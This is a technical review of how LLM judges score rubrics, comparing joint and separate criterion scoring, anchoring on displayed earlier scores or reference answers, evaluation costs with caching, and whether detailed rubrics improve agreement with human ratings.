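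The 2024 Arena-Hard study provides better evidence against strong anchoring. GPT-4o scored completeness before conciseness in the same output, and the two scores correlated at about −0.28. A judge that mostly copied its earlier scores would not produce a negative correlation. Joint scoring therefore does not always produce anchoring as strong as the *b* of 0.81 in the calculation for GPT-4, even among models of that period.

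To find out whether joint scoring caused the high correlations, Feuer and colleagues would have to compute the correlations between separately scored criteria, preferably over single answers.

### Three current judges, run both ways

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has the largest comparison for current models. It uses 1,021 texts from seven benchmarks with human judgments, divided into nine panels. The texts include chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, learners' essays and dialogues, and they yield 5,003 pairs of one text and one criterion. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their developers' faster and cheaper ranges. They ran in *Autorubric*, with the same criteria and the same order of answer options whether the criteria were scored together or separately.

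| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, joint minus separate (points) | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without the learners' essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when joint scoring was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Separate scoring was not generally more accurate than joint scoring. Across 27 comparisons (three judges on nine panels), joint scoring was more accurate in 13, less accurate in 11, and exactly equal in three. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in four comparisons, two in each direction. After correction for the number of comparisons, only two differences remained clearly significant, and both favoured joint scoring, with gains of 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini on ELLIPSE, the panel of learners' essays.

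ELLIPSE is an unusual panel because the judges scored its essays far too low. When Luna scored each criterion in a separate call, its scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human raters' and matched theirs exactly for only 14.1% of pairs. Scoring the criteria together reduced the average gap to 1.05 levels.

The gain was uneven. Luna's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology, from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary and from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. We would expect this pattern if Luna was less harsh on cohesion than on the other traits and joint scoring pulled the levels toward each other. If so, anchoring improved accuracy by moving the harshest scores toward a milder one. Accuracy alone can't confirm this explanation, but because it is possible, the ELLIPSE gains are not evidence that anchoring was absent.

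Switching modes affected individual verdicts more than overall accuracy. Nearly a quarter of Luna's verdicts changed between modes, though many would also have changed in a repeat run of the same mode. To measure that variation, the study repeated the joint run on about 10% of the texts. On those texts, verdicts from different modes agreed less often than verdicts from the two joint runs, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. All three differences were statistically significant. Switching modes improved some verdicts and made others worse, so the changes largely cancelled out in overall accuracy.

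The two runs were also eight days apart and used model names without version dates, so an unannounced model update could explain some of the difference.

Even if joint and separate scoring are equally accurate on each criterion, a judge's errors on different criteria may occur together more often in one mode than in the other. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two criteria. If its errors are independent, it gets both wrong for 4% of texts. If they always occur together, it gets both wrong for 20%, so the total score is badly wrong much more often, even though accuracy on each criterion is the same. To test for anchoring, we would need to know whether errors occur together more often in joint scoring than in separate scoring.

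The modes also differ in ways unrelated to earlier scores. Luna used about half as many reasoning tokens in total in joint scoring as in separate scoring, and Gemini and DeepSeek used about a third fewer, so each criterion got less reasoning. But joint scoring also shows the judge the whole rubric. If the rubric has a separate criterion for factual accuracy, a judge that sees it may be less likely to lower the fluency score for a factual error, and a separate call can remove that information. The net effect on scoring accuracy might be close to zero even if each of these effects is substantial.

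### Mistakes that survive both modes

If the main problem were scores influencing each other within one output, separate calls should make different judges' mistakes less alike, because each judge's own error on the first score would no longer affect the rest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* allows a rough check. It compares the LLM judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The study took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers from each of seven panels, 84 in all, and counted how often the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer.

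They did so in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) in separate calls and 243 of 251 (96.8%) in joint scoring. If the judges had erred independently, the expected figure would have been about half. That estimate already allows for general harshness, since it uses each judge's rate of giving the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label.

Jev's most confident errors are an extreme sample. When the LLM judges scored the criteria in separate calls, they repeated Jev's errors as a whole 18.8 to 34.2 percentage points more often than expected on six of the panels, and 8.6 points more often on ELLIPSE. When they scored the criteria together, the figures were similar, at 19.1 to 30.8 points on the six panels and 6.8 points on ELLIPSE.

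The result was similar but weaker for a second classifier-like model, Perplexity's Decider. The LLM judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors when they scored criteria in separate calls and 88.1% when they scored them together, while about 48% was expected. The exception was ELLIPSE, where they repeated its errors no more often than expected.

Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters often disagreed. Six of the panels had several people rate each text, and those panels account for 72 of Jev's 84 confident mistakes. The raters disagreed on 62 of the 72. When raters disagree, a judge that differs from their average may be reading the criterion in a defensible way, and other judges may read it the same way. But the LLM judges also repeated errors on texts where the raters were unanimous.

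The judges also agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven panels, under both separate and joint scoring. The study measures agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On ELLIPSE, Jev and the LLM judges agreed with each other at .38 and with the labels at .18 when the LLM judges used separate calls, and at .42 and .21 when they scored the criteria jointly.

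Shared errors limit how much a developer gains by combining judges. For each of Jev's confident mistakes, the study took the median verdict of the three LLM judges. With separate calls, the median matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of 84 cases. With joint scoring, it matched in all 83 cases that every judge scored. Separate calls can't fix a misreading that comes from the text or the wording of the criterion, because both are still in the prompt. Even with high reasoning effort and separate calls, the judges repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors.

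### What separate calls cost

With separate calls, the judge has to read the text once per criterion. If the text has *T* tokens and there are *k* criteria of *C* tokens each, joint scoring reads T + kC tokens and separate scoring reads k(T + C). For a text of 2,000 tokens and ten criteria of 50 tokens each, joint scoring reads 2,500 tokens and separate scoring reads 20,500, or 8.2 times as many. This ratio approaches *k* for long texts and 1 for very short ones, although any fixed instructions raise it because the judge has to read them in every call too.

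The bill rises less than this, for two reasons. Providers charge less for input they have recently processed and stored (prompt caching). The judge also has to write something about every criterion in either mode, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna's costs in the study imply that a cached token costs about a tenth as much as an ordinary input token, and an output token about six times as much.

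Suppose the judge writes 200 tokens per criterion, including any reasoning. In units of one ordinary input token, and ignoring the small surcharge for storing text in the cache, the costs are:

| | Joint | Separate, no caching | Separate, text cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,500 | 20,500 | 4,300 |
| Output | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | 14,500 | 32,500 | 16,300 |

Separate scoring then costs 2.2 times as much as joint scoring without caching, and 1.1 times as much with caching. If the judge writes only a number, output adds little to the cost, so the input ratio matters more.

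To get the saving in the last column, the developer has to put the text before the criterion, because a cache only covers the opening that prompts share, which ends where the criterion changes. *Autorubric* put the criterion first in the study, so the cache covered its fixed instructions but almost never the text. All but three of Luna's separate requests were charged the full price for rereading the text. Reversing the order might be an easy improvement, but it would also change the prompt, so the developer should check that the scores stay as good.

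The measured differences in cost were moderate even so. Separate scoring took 5,003 requests and joint scoring 1,021, a ratio of 4.9. These are the costs for all nine panels:

| | Joint | Separate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | 1.23 |

DeepSeek's ratio is low partly because the service that routed its requests used a different mix of suppliers for each run, which affected the bill. At DeepSeek's list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56. Without caching, Luna's would have been 2.36.

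The extra cost of scoring criteria separately tends to grow with the number of criteria, but much more slowly than the number of requests. Gemini's separate calls cost 1.33 times as much as joint scoring on the medical conversations, which averaged two criteria each, and 2.47 times as much on whole dialogues with ten criteria.

With joint scoring, one bad reply can lose every verdict for a text, a drawback that the cost figures leave out. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts to five failed joint requests, but only nine verdicts to nine failed separate requests.

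Classifier-like models such as Jev might avoid the choice between joint and separate scoring. Jev reads all the criteria in one request and writes no scores that could influence later ones. It judged all nine panels for $0.063, about a sixteenth of Luna's cost with joint scoring, and was significantly less accurate than a joint LLM judge in only three of 27 comparisons. However, the study didn't test whether Jev's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria are in the request.

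## How far does an earlier score shown to the judge pull its verdict?

A judge that moves toward a displayed score isn't necessarily making a mistake. If a competent reviewer gave a summary a 2, that is evidence about the summary, and a judge that would otherwise give it a 4 has some reason to reconsider. Suppose each score equals the true quality plus random error, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average is then

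estimate = (1 − w) × own score + w × earlier score

where *w* is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. If the reviewer and the judge are equally reliable, *w* is 0.5 and the judge should answer 3. If the reviewer's error variance is three times the judge's, *w* is 0.25 and the answer is 3.5. If the earlier score is a random number, *w* is 0 and the judge should stay at 4.

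An anchor can be informative or uninformative, and the judge often has no way to distinguish the two. The prompt labels even a random score as an earlier score, so moving toward it may still be a reasonable use of the information provided.

Even when a judge has good reason to move its score toward an earlier one, doing so can harm whoever uses the scores. A developer who asks for a second opinion usually plans to combine it with the first. If the first score is 2 and an independent second score would be 4, their average is 3. If the second judge sees the 2 and answers 3, the average falls to 2.5, and the first opinion gets three-quarters of the weight instead of half. If a writer has revised the text since the first score, that score is also weaker evidence about the new draft.

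### Random scores shown to eight judges

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether random earlier scores affect judges. They used 20 texts by GPT-5.2, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and screened them for moderate to good quality. Eight models then gave each text one overall score from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The prompt took one of three forms:

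- No metadata: the judge received only the task, the text and the rubric.
- Revision notice: the prompt added that the text was a revision.
- Earlier score: the prompt added the revision notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a "prior score" that the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to 3.99.

The earlier scores were all below 4 because the experiment imitated a workflow in which only rejected texts come back for another evaluation. Each model scored each text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures, and 185,271 of the 192,000 calls returned a usable score. The table compares the earlier-score condition with the no-metadata condition.

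| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
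| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though two of them only just. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the 20 tasks, because repeated calls on the same text don't show how much the drop varies between texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop in points but also by far the widest interval, so its drop probably varied a lot between texts. Relative to the spread of each judge's own scores, the drop was largest for Llama-3.2-3B (0.71 standard deviations) and GPT-4.1 (0.67), compared with 0.44 for Claude. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Within the Llama family, scores from the 3-billion-parameter model shifted most, while those from the 8-billion and 70-billion models hardly changed. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

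A shift of less than half a point can change many verdicts when many texts score near the threshold. GPT-4.1 accepted about 14 fewer texts per 100 evaluations, and Claude about 22 fewer, although the texts were identical. The small increases for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance.

The effect also depended on the task. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.34 for factual questions, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code review. Temperature made no clear difference.

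Scores near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise, so some of the drop could be a ceiling effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this on the 60 combinations of model and task whose average score without metadata was at least 3 and below 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, by 0.227 on average (95% interval 0.098 to 0.343), so a ceiling effect can't explain the whole drop.

### Does a lower score pull harder?

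If the judges were anchoring, an earlier score of 1 should lower the verdict more than one of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked for this in GPT-4.1's token probabilities on one creative-writing text, which they chose because it had shown a strong effect. They showed the judge earlier scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9 and made 100 calls for each at temperature 0.

Without metadata, the first digit of GPT-4.1's score was 5 with probability 0.926 and 4 with probability 0.074. With an earlier score in the prompt, the probability of a 4 rose to 1.000 and was virtually the same for all four earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the metadata mattered but the size of the earlier score made little difference. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker form of this pattern, with a drop of 0.12 points. The two larger Llama models barely responded, so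 their results can't be used to distinguish between the explanations.

The GPT-4.1 probe is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only the first digit of the score. The average score with metadata was 4.358 even though practically every score began with a 4, so GPT-4.1 must have been writing decimals. The first-digit probability had already reached 1.000, so it couldn't rise further, and it would be the same whether the judge wrote 4.2 or 4.5. The size of the earlier score may have affected the decimals without changing the probe's result.

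The size of the earlier score clearly did matter in a summarisation task used to test remedies on GPT-4.1. With the same four earlier scores, the verdict rose by 0.267 for every extra point in the earlier score. If that relationship is a straight line, the judge gave the summary about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1 and 4.2 after a 3.9.

### Anchoring, or a penalty for revised work?

The drop in scores has at least two other possible explanations. The judge may hold it against a text that it needed revising. It may also infer from any earlier score below 4 that the text has already failed, in which case a 1 and a 3.9 carry the same message. High earlier scores would help to separate these explanations. For a text that the judge would otherwise give a 4, they make different predictions:

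| Earlier score shown | Anchoring | Penalty for revised work | Inference from an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large drop | drop | drop |
| 3.9 | almost no change | same drop | same drop |
| 5 | rise | same drop | no drop, perhaps a rise |

Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test the last row, because every earlier score was below the threshold. They also had no control with an irrelevant number, such as a ticket number, in the same position. They point out that comparing the earlier-score condition with the revision notice doesn't replace this control, because the earlier-score prompt also adds an attempt number.

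The results for GPT-4.1 suggest different explanations for different texts. On the creative-writing text, the revision notice alone lowered the average from 5.00 to 4.80, almost a third of the full drop to 4.358. At least part of that drop therefore occurred without an earlier score.

The summarisation task fits anchoring much better. GPT-4.1 gave the summary 4.245 without metadata and 3.817 with it. The four displayed scores averaged 2.475, so the judge moved about 24% of the way toward them. This is close to the slope of 0.267, as we would expect from the weighted average at the start of this section. Extending the line to an earlier score of 4.245 gives a verdict of 4.29, almost the same as without metadata. A flat penalty for revision would have made the extended line's verdict lower than the one without metadata. A weight of about a quarter would be reasonable if the earlier reviewer's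 error variance were three times GPT-4.1's and both had scored the same draft.

Two texts are too few to show which explanation is more common. The main experiment used random earlier scores for all 20 texts, so regressing the verdict on the displayed score, separately for each text and judge, would be an easy way to find out.

### Showing the judge a wrong label

Labels provide a better test, because a shift toward a wrong label can be distinguished from general harshness. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then classified the items again.

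Of the 222 items that the classifier mislabeled, GPT-4.1 labeled 48 correctly without metadata and 51 with a revision notice. When the prompt also showed the classifier's wrong label, it corrected only 25. Showing the label and the metadata around it therefore cut corrections by about half, while the revision notice alone did not reduce them.

For the 219 items that the classifier had got right, the researchers randomly picked one of the two wrong labels and displayed it as the earlier verdict. Here are GPT-4.1's answers, converted from percentages to counts:

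| GPT-4.1's answer | No metadata | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 167 | 150 |
| The wrong label chosen for display | 25 | 41 |
| Anything else | 27 | 28 |

Nearly all of GPT-4.1's drop in accuracy came from switches to the displayed wrong label. Of the 167 items it had classified correctly without metadata, 17 (10.2%, 95% interval 5.9% to 15.1%) switched to that label. This is the study's clearest evidence that judges move toward a particular earlier verdict, because metadata that merely made GPT-4.1 harsher or less careful should also have increased its use of the other wrong label.

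Showing the classifier's labels wouldn't necessarily make the whole system worse. The experiment displayed only wrong labels, but in ordinary use about half would be right. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 was correct on 48 + 167 = 215 of the 441 items (48.8%), about as accurate as the classifier (49.7%). For this judge, the labels were informative on average. If the real labels were displayed, GPT-4.1 would lose 23 corrections on the items the classifier got wrong. Its overall accuracy would stay the same if it classified 190 of the 219 items the classifier got right correctly, instead of 167. Nobody tested that condition. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research on people in which seeing earlier scores helped raters whose own ratings were noisy.

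### What a warning and step-by-step analysis changed

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. One told the judge to analyse the text step by step, criterion by criterion, before scoring. The other warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. On the summarisation task, neither reduced GPT-4.1's drop:

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with an earlier score | Change | 95% interval | Slope |
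|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | −0.462 to −0.395 | 0.267 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | −0.703 to −0.565 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.479 to −0.435 | −0.007 |

Step-by-step analysis enlarged the drop because it raised the score without metadata and left the score with metadata practically unchanged. But the slope nearly doubled, so the judge did become more sensitive to the size of the earlier score. The analysis may have come too late to help. The required reply lists the score before the rationale, and if GPT-4.1 filled in the fields in that order, it chose the score before writing its explanation. The step-by-step instruction increased total token use by 17.7%, compared with 6.2% for the warning.

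The warning removed the influence of the earlier score's size but left a flat drop of nearly half a point. That looks more like a penalty for the text's history than like anchoring. The warning also raised the score on prompts without metadata, so a developer who tested it only on prompts with metadata would see the score rise from 3.817 to 4.043 and might wrongly conclude that it had fixed half the problem.

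On the compliance labels, the warning did help. These are the results for the 219 items that the original classifier had got right:

| Prompt | Accuracy, no metadata | Accuracy, wrong label shown | Correct answers that switched to the displayed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

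With the warning, the displayed label caused no net loss of accuracy (95% interval −5.0 to +4.6 points). The improvement over the original prompt was 7.8 points (interval 1.8 to 13.7). Step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 less accurate even without metadata, and the study's results were inconclusive on whether it changed the effect of the label.

The warning worked less well on items the classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of these without metadata and 22.5% with the wrong label, so the label still reduced corrections by about a quarter. With step-by-step analysis, the rate fell from 36.9% to 22.5%.

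The warning may stop the judge from following a particular score or label without stopping it from marking down revised work, which would explain these results. A general markdown lowers a numerical score but may have little effect on the choice between three labels, where the revision notice alone did no harm. This is a hypothesis based on one model, one summary and one set of labels. Removing the metadata avoids both problems, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it wherever the workflow allows.

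### Reference answers and examples with scores

Developers often include a scored reference answer, or a scored example from another task, in the prompt to inform the judge's verdict. If the response closely resembles an answer that deserves a 3, it probably deserves about a 3 too. The judge makes an error if it moves its score toward 3 when the two answers differ in quality.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested how reference answers at each score from 1 to 5 affected the scores that LLM judges gave. The human scores and the reference answers worth a 5 came from two datasets with 4,781 responses in all. For each lower score, one OpenAI model wrote an answer to match the rubric's description, and another checked it. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give the response a similar score. When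 the reference had a 5, the judges agreed best with the human scores, and Li and colleagues did not see this pull toward the reference's score.

A pull toward 5 may have been harder to notice because DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses even without a reference. A perfect answer is also more useful to the judge than a mediocre one, because the judge can check the response against it. Each score came with a different answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the text beside it. Isolating the number would require attaching different scores to the same reference answer.

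Li and colleagues also made changes that introduced no earlier score at all. They reordered the rubric's descriptions of the five scores, or replaced the numerals with letters or Roman numerals. The table gives the share of scores that changed on the larger dataset, BiGGen Bench:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions run from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 46.2% |
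| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 34.9% |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 19.9% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer worth 5 | 45.5% | 39.0% | 36.5% |

These rates measure how often scores changed, not how often they were wrong. The reference answer changed the most scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but it also improved accuracy. Reordering or relabelling changed about a fifth of GPT-4o's scores but had little effect on its rank correlation with human scores, which stayed between .56 and .60. Some scores would presumably have changed in a repeat run anyway, even at the study's temperature of 0.

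*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats rubric scoring as a multiple-choice question and finds that a score's position in the list affects whether the judge chooses it, in ways that differ between models. The order of the criteria in a multi-criterion prompt also had a significant effect. Judges may also prefer some numbers to others. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* cites researchers who estimated such preferences by having models generate random numbers. Tests of anchoring should therefore compare different displayed scores within one fixed prompt layout.

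Examples from other tasks can also act as anchors. Li and colleagues began their study after they added one example of a 4-point response to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant and saw the scores of unrelated responses shift. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), a study of translation quality with models of that time, reports an extreme case. Without examples, the model never gave a translation a score of 79. After it saw a single example with that score, 79 became its most common score, which left little information about the quality of individual translations.

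More examples might dilute the influence of any one score. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) explored this idea by giving the judge many scored examples, with or without written reasons. But the examples came from the model's own earlier evaluations, so a consistent bias in those evaluations could carry over to the new scores.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, deliberately used an anchor to steady the judge's scale. They showed GPT-5.4 an example answer to a different question, with its score, before it rated each of four candidate answers from 1 to 10. A trial counted as correct if the best candidate alone got the highest score. Accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a good one and 73.8% with a bad one. An example from another category of question worked as well as a good one from the same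 category. The differences are about as large as the uncertainty, roughly two points either way. When each score was the average of eight calls, the benefit disappeared (81.7% with a bad example, 81.5% without).

This measure can't show how far the example pulled the scores, because an equal shift in all four scores leaves the winner unchanged. Such a shift would still matter under a fixed acceptance threshold like the one in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment.

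### Why models move toward numbers

Studies of numerical estimation have the controls that the judging experiments lack. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used 60 questions that followed Tversky and Kahneman's two steps, a higher-or-lower judgment and then an estimate. Each question had a high and a low anchor, and the strength of the effect was

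anchor index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, anchors of 10 and 65 led to median estimates of 25 and 45, which gives an index of (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. Human studies usually find 0.4 to 0.6. GPT-4o had an index of 0.34, DeepSeek-R1 0.28 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.39.

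Another 40 questions began with a plainly irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. GPT-4o met the criterion for anchoring on 13% of these, compared with 37% of the two-step questions. DeepSeek-R1's figures were 15% and 32%. So models may be more susceptible to numbers that seem relevant to the question, as an earlier score does. The comparison is rough because the two sets had different questions and different criteria. The criterion for irrelevant numbers counted any sufficiently large and statistically significant change, even one away from the anchor.

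Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, did check the direction. They put a slot-machine number before each of 100 multiple-choice questions, and in the control they replaced it with a string of X's of the same length in tokens. Low numbers moved the estimates of all four models down, and high numbers moved them up. Among the instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B moved down by 14% of the range of options and up by 20%, while Llama-3.1-8B moved down by 6% and up by 2%. A penalty can't explain movement in both directions, so irrelevant numbers do act as anchors, at least in estimation.

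Huang and colleagues also used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B. This method disrupts the model's processing of the input, then restores the internal state at one layer and token at a time to see how far the original answer returns. On ten questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle. The researchers concluded from this that anchoring is shallow and that later reasoning could dilute it. Owusu and colleagues also found the anchoring signal fairly early in Llama, but in the middle and late layers of Qwen. Low and high anchors involved nearly the same layers within each model.

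The evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. The two reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' comparison had the lowest overall anchoring rates, at 22% and 25% of questions, but GPT-4o's rate was only slightly higher, at 27%. A prompt that made the model set its own standard before answering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 35% to 25% but left Qwen2.5-7B's at about 40%. Asking for careful thought did not help either model. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two reasoning models, still lowered its scores by 0.269 points in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment.

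Findings about estimation may not carry over to judging. Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose internals Huang and colleagues examined, anchored on more than a third of their estimation questions. As a judge, it was the only one of the eight models with no clear response to the earlier score. One possible reason is that a judge can read the text it scores, whereas a model estimating the number of fjords in Norway has little information besides the anchor. Consistent with this, Owusu and Feldman had earlier found that models with low confidence in their answers were more susceptible to anchors.

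### Overall scores and single criteria

Most of this evidence concerns overall verdicts. Kapetanovic and colleagues' rubric for summaries and code drew on SummEval's criteria, but the judge was shown one overall score and returned one. Lail and Markham also used overall scores, as did the study with the score of 79. Only Li and colleagues had judges score one named criterion per call, and the reference answer's score was for that same criterion. None of these experiments tested whether showing a score for one criterion, such as accuracy, changes the judge's score for another, such as fluency. The closest evidence comes from joint scoring, where the earlier score is the judge's own.

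If a displayed overall score pulls every criterion score, it should also make the criteria look more alike. Suppose a judge's accuracy and fluency scores have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.30, and the judge then moves both a quarter of the way toward an overall score in the prompt. If that score is the same for every text, the correlation doesn't change. If it is random between 0 and 4, it has a variance of 1.33, and the correlation becomes

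(0.75² × 0.30 + 0.25² × 1.33) / (0.75² + 0.25² × 1.33) = 0.39

An informative score raises the correlation more, to 0.54 if the displayed score is the exact average of the judge's accuracy and fluency scores for each text. This would look like halo to someone who sees only the resulting scores, even if the judge kept the two criteria separate when it read the text.

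## Do clearer criteria, required evidence or calibration help?

Separate calls and prompts without earlier scores remove the anchors, but a judge can still confuse the criteria. Developers have also tried writing clearer or narrower criteria, requiring evidence for each score, and correcting the scores afterwards with human labels. Nearly all tests of these remedies measure agreement with human scores, which is only loosely related to how much a judge confuses the criteria.

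Imagine a judge that ignores the named criterion and always returns the average of a text's four true qualities. If every pair of qualities correlates at ρ, its score correlates with each of them at

√((1 + 3ρ) / 4)

This is 0.79 when ρ = 0.5, far better than most results in this section, even though the judge gives the same score for all four criteria. A remedy can therefore improve agreement just by making the judge's overall assessment more accurate.

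### How much do detailed instructions add?

A detailed definition should reduce criterion confusion by telling the judge which properties count. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested this on 34 criteria from eight datasets, with models that are now out of date. One prompt asked only about the quality of the response, a second named the criterion, and a third also defined it and described each score. These are the average Pearson correlations with human scores:

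| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | .414 | .468 | .469 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .269 | .310 | .313 |
| Llama 3 70B | .299 | .349 | .367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | .324 | .367 | .334 |
| Llama 3 8B | .256 | .294 | .352 |
| Mistral | .261 | .259 | .311 |

Giving GPT-4-Turbo the full rubric instead of just the criterion's name raised its correlation by only .001. Of the models that improved, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 gained the least, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral gained over .05. Phi-3 got worse. Detail helped more with unusual criteria. On one collection of stories, the average correlation rose from .273 to .340. Its criteria include "logicality", meaning how far a story obeys common sense, which few readers would guess from the name.

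For SummEval's fluency criterion, the judge's correlation with expert scores was .310 when the prompt asked about quality, .314 when it named fluency and .312 with the full rubric. The judge may have given the same score whatever the criterion, or its fluency and quality scores may have differed but matched the experts equally well. Correlating the judge's scores across prompts would show which. Hu and colleagues measured spillover directly and found that longer definitions barely reduced it in GPT-3.5.

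Later work finds larger gains for some judges. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score student essays with the original rubric and with an edited one that added context and three scored example essays. Both versions used a separate call for each criterion. The human raters used the original rubric. The table shows Kendall's τ between the judges' scores and the human scores for one set of argumentative essays.

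| Criterion | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | .474 | .552 | .552 | .552 |
| Organisation | .497 | .544 | .547 | .529 |
| Word choice | .452 | .554 | .547 | .507 |
| Sentence fluency | .459 | .553 | .559 | .523 |
| Conventions | .362 | .472 | .491 | .487 |

GPT-4o improved significantly on all five criteria, but Llama got significantly worse on three. The study didn't separate the effect of the context from that of the examples or measure criterion confusion.

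The examples might even have encouraged halo. Huynh and colleagues chose one essay with high scores on every criterion, one with middling scores and one with low scores, so no example was strong on one criterion and weak on another. An essay with good ideas and poor spelling would be a better example for teaching a judge to score the criteria separately.

### Does the wording give away the verdict?

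Bagaria and colleagues measured how well a criterion's text alone predicts a judge's verdict. They had Qwen2.5-7B judge four models' answers to HealthBench's medical conversations, which come with about 43,000 yes/no criteria. For each of the four models, they trained a classifier on 80% of the criteria and tested it on the rest.

| Model that wrote the answers | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner verdict | Classifier's accuracy | Classifier's balanced accuracy |
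|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 89.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama | 88.1% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| MedGemma | 83.4% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| MedLlama | 78.3% | 90.0% | 88.1% |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on satisfied and violated criteria, so always guessing the same verdict gives 50%. It is the better measure here because most verdicts were the same. The exact figures need confirmation because the cross-validation and held-out test averages match to three decimals on every measure, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

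The words "fail", "pass" and "not" appeared more often in criteria that the judge found violated, and those criteria also tended to be longer. The judge might be reacting to negative wording, but longer criteria may also be harder to meet because they ask for more. If 90% of responses meet the easy half of the criteria and 10% meet the hard half, a classifier that recognises the hard criteria can predict the judge's verdicts with 90% balanced accuracy, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

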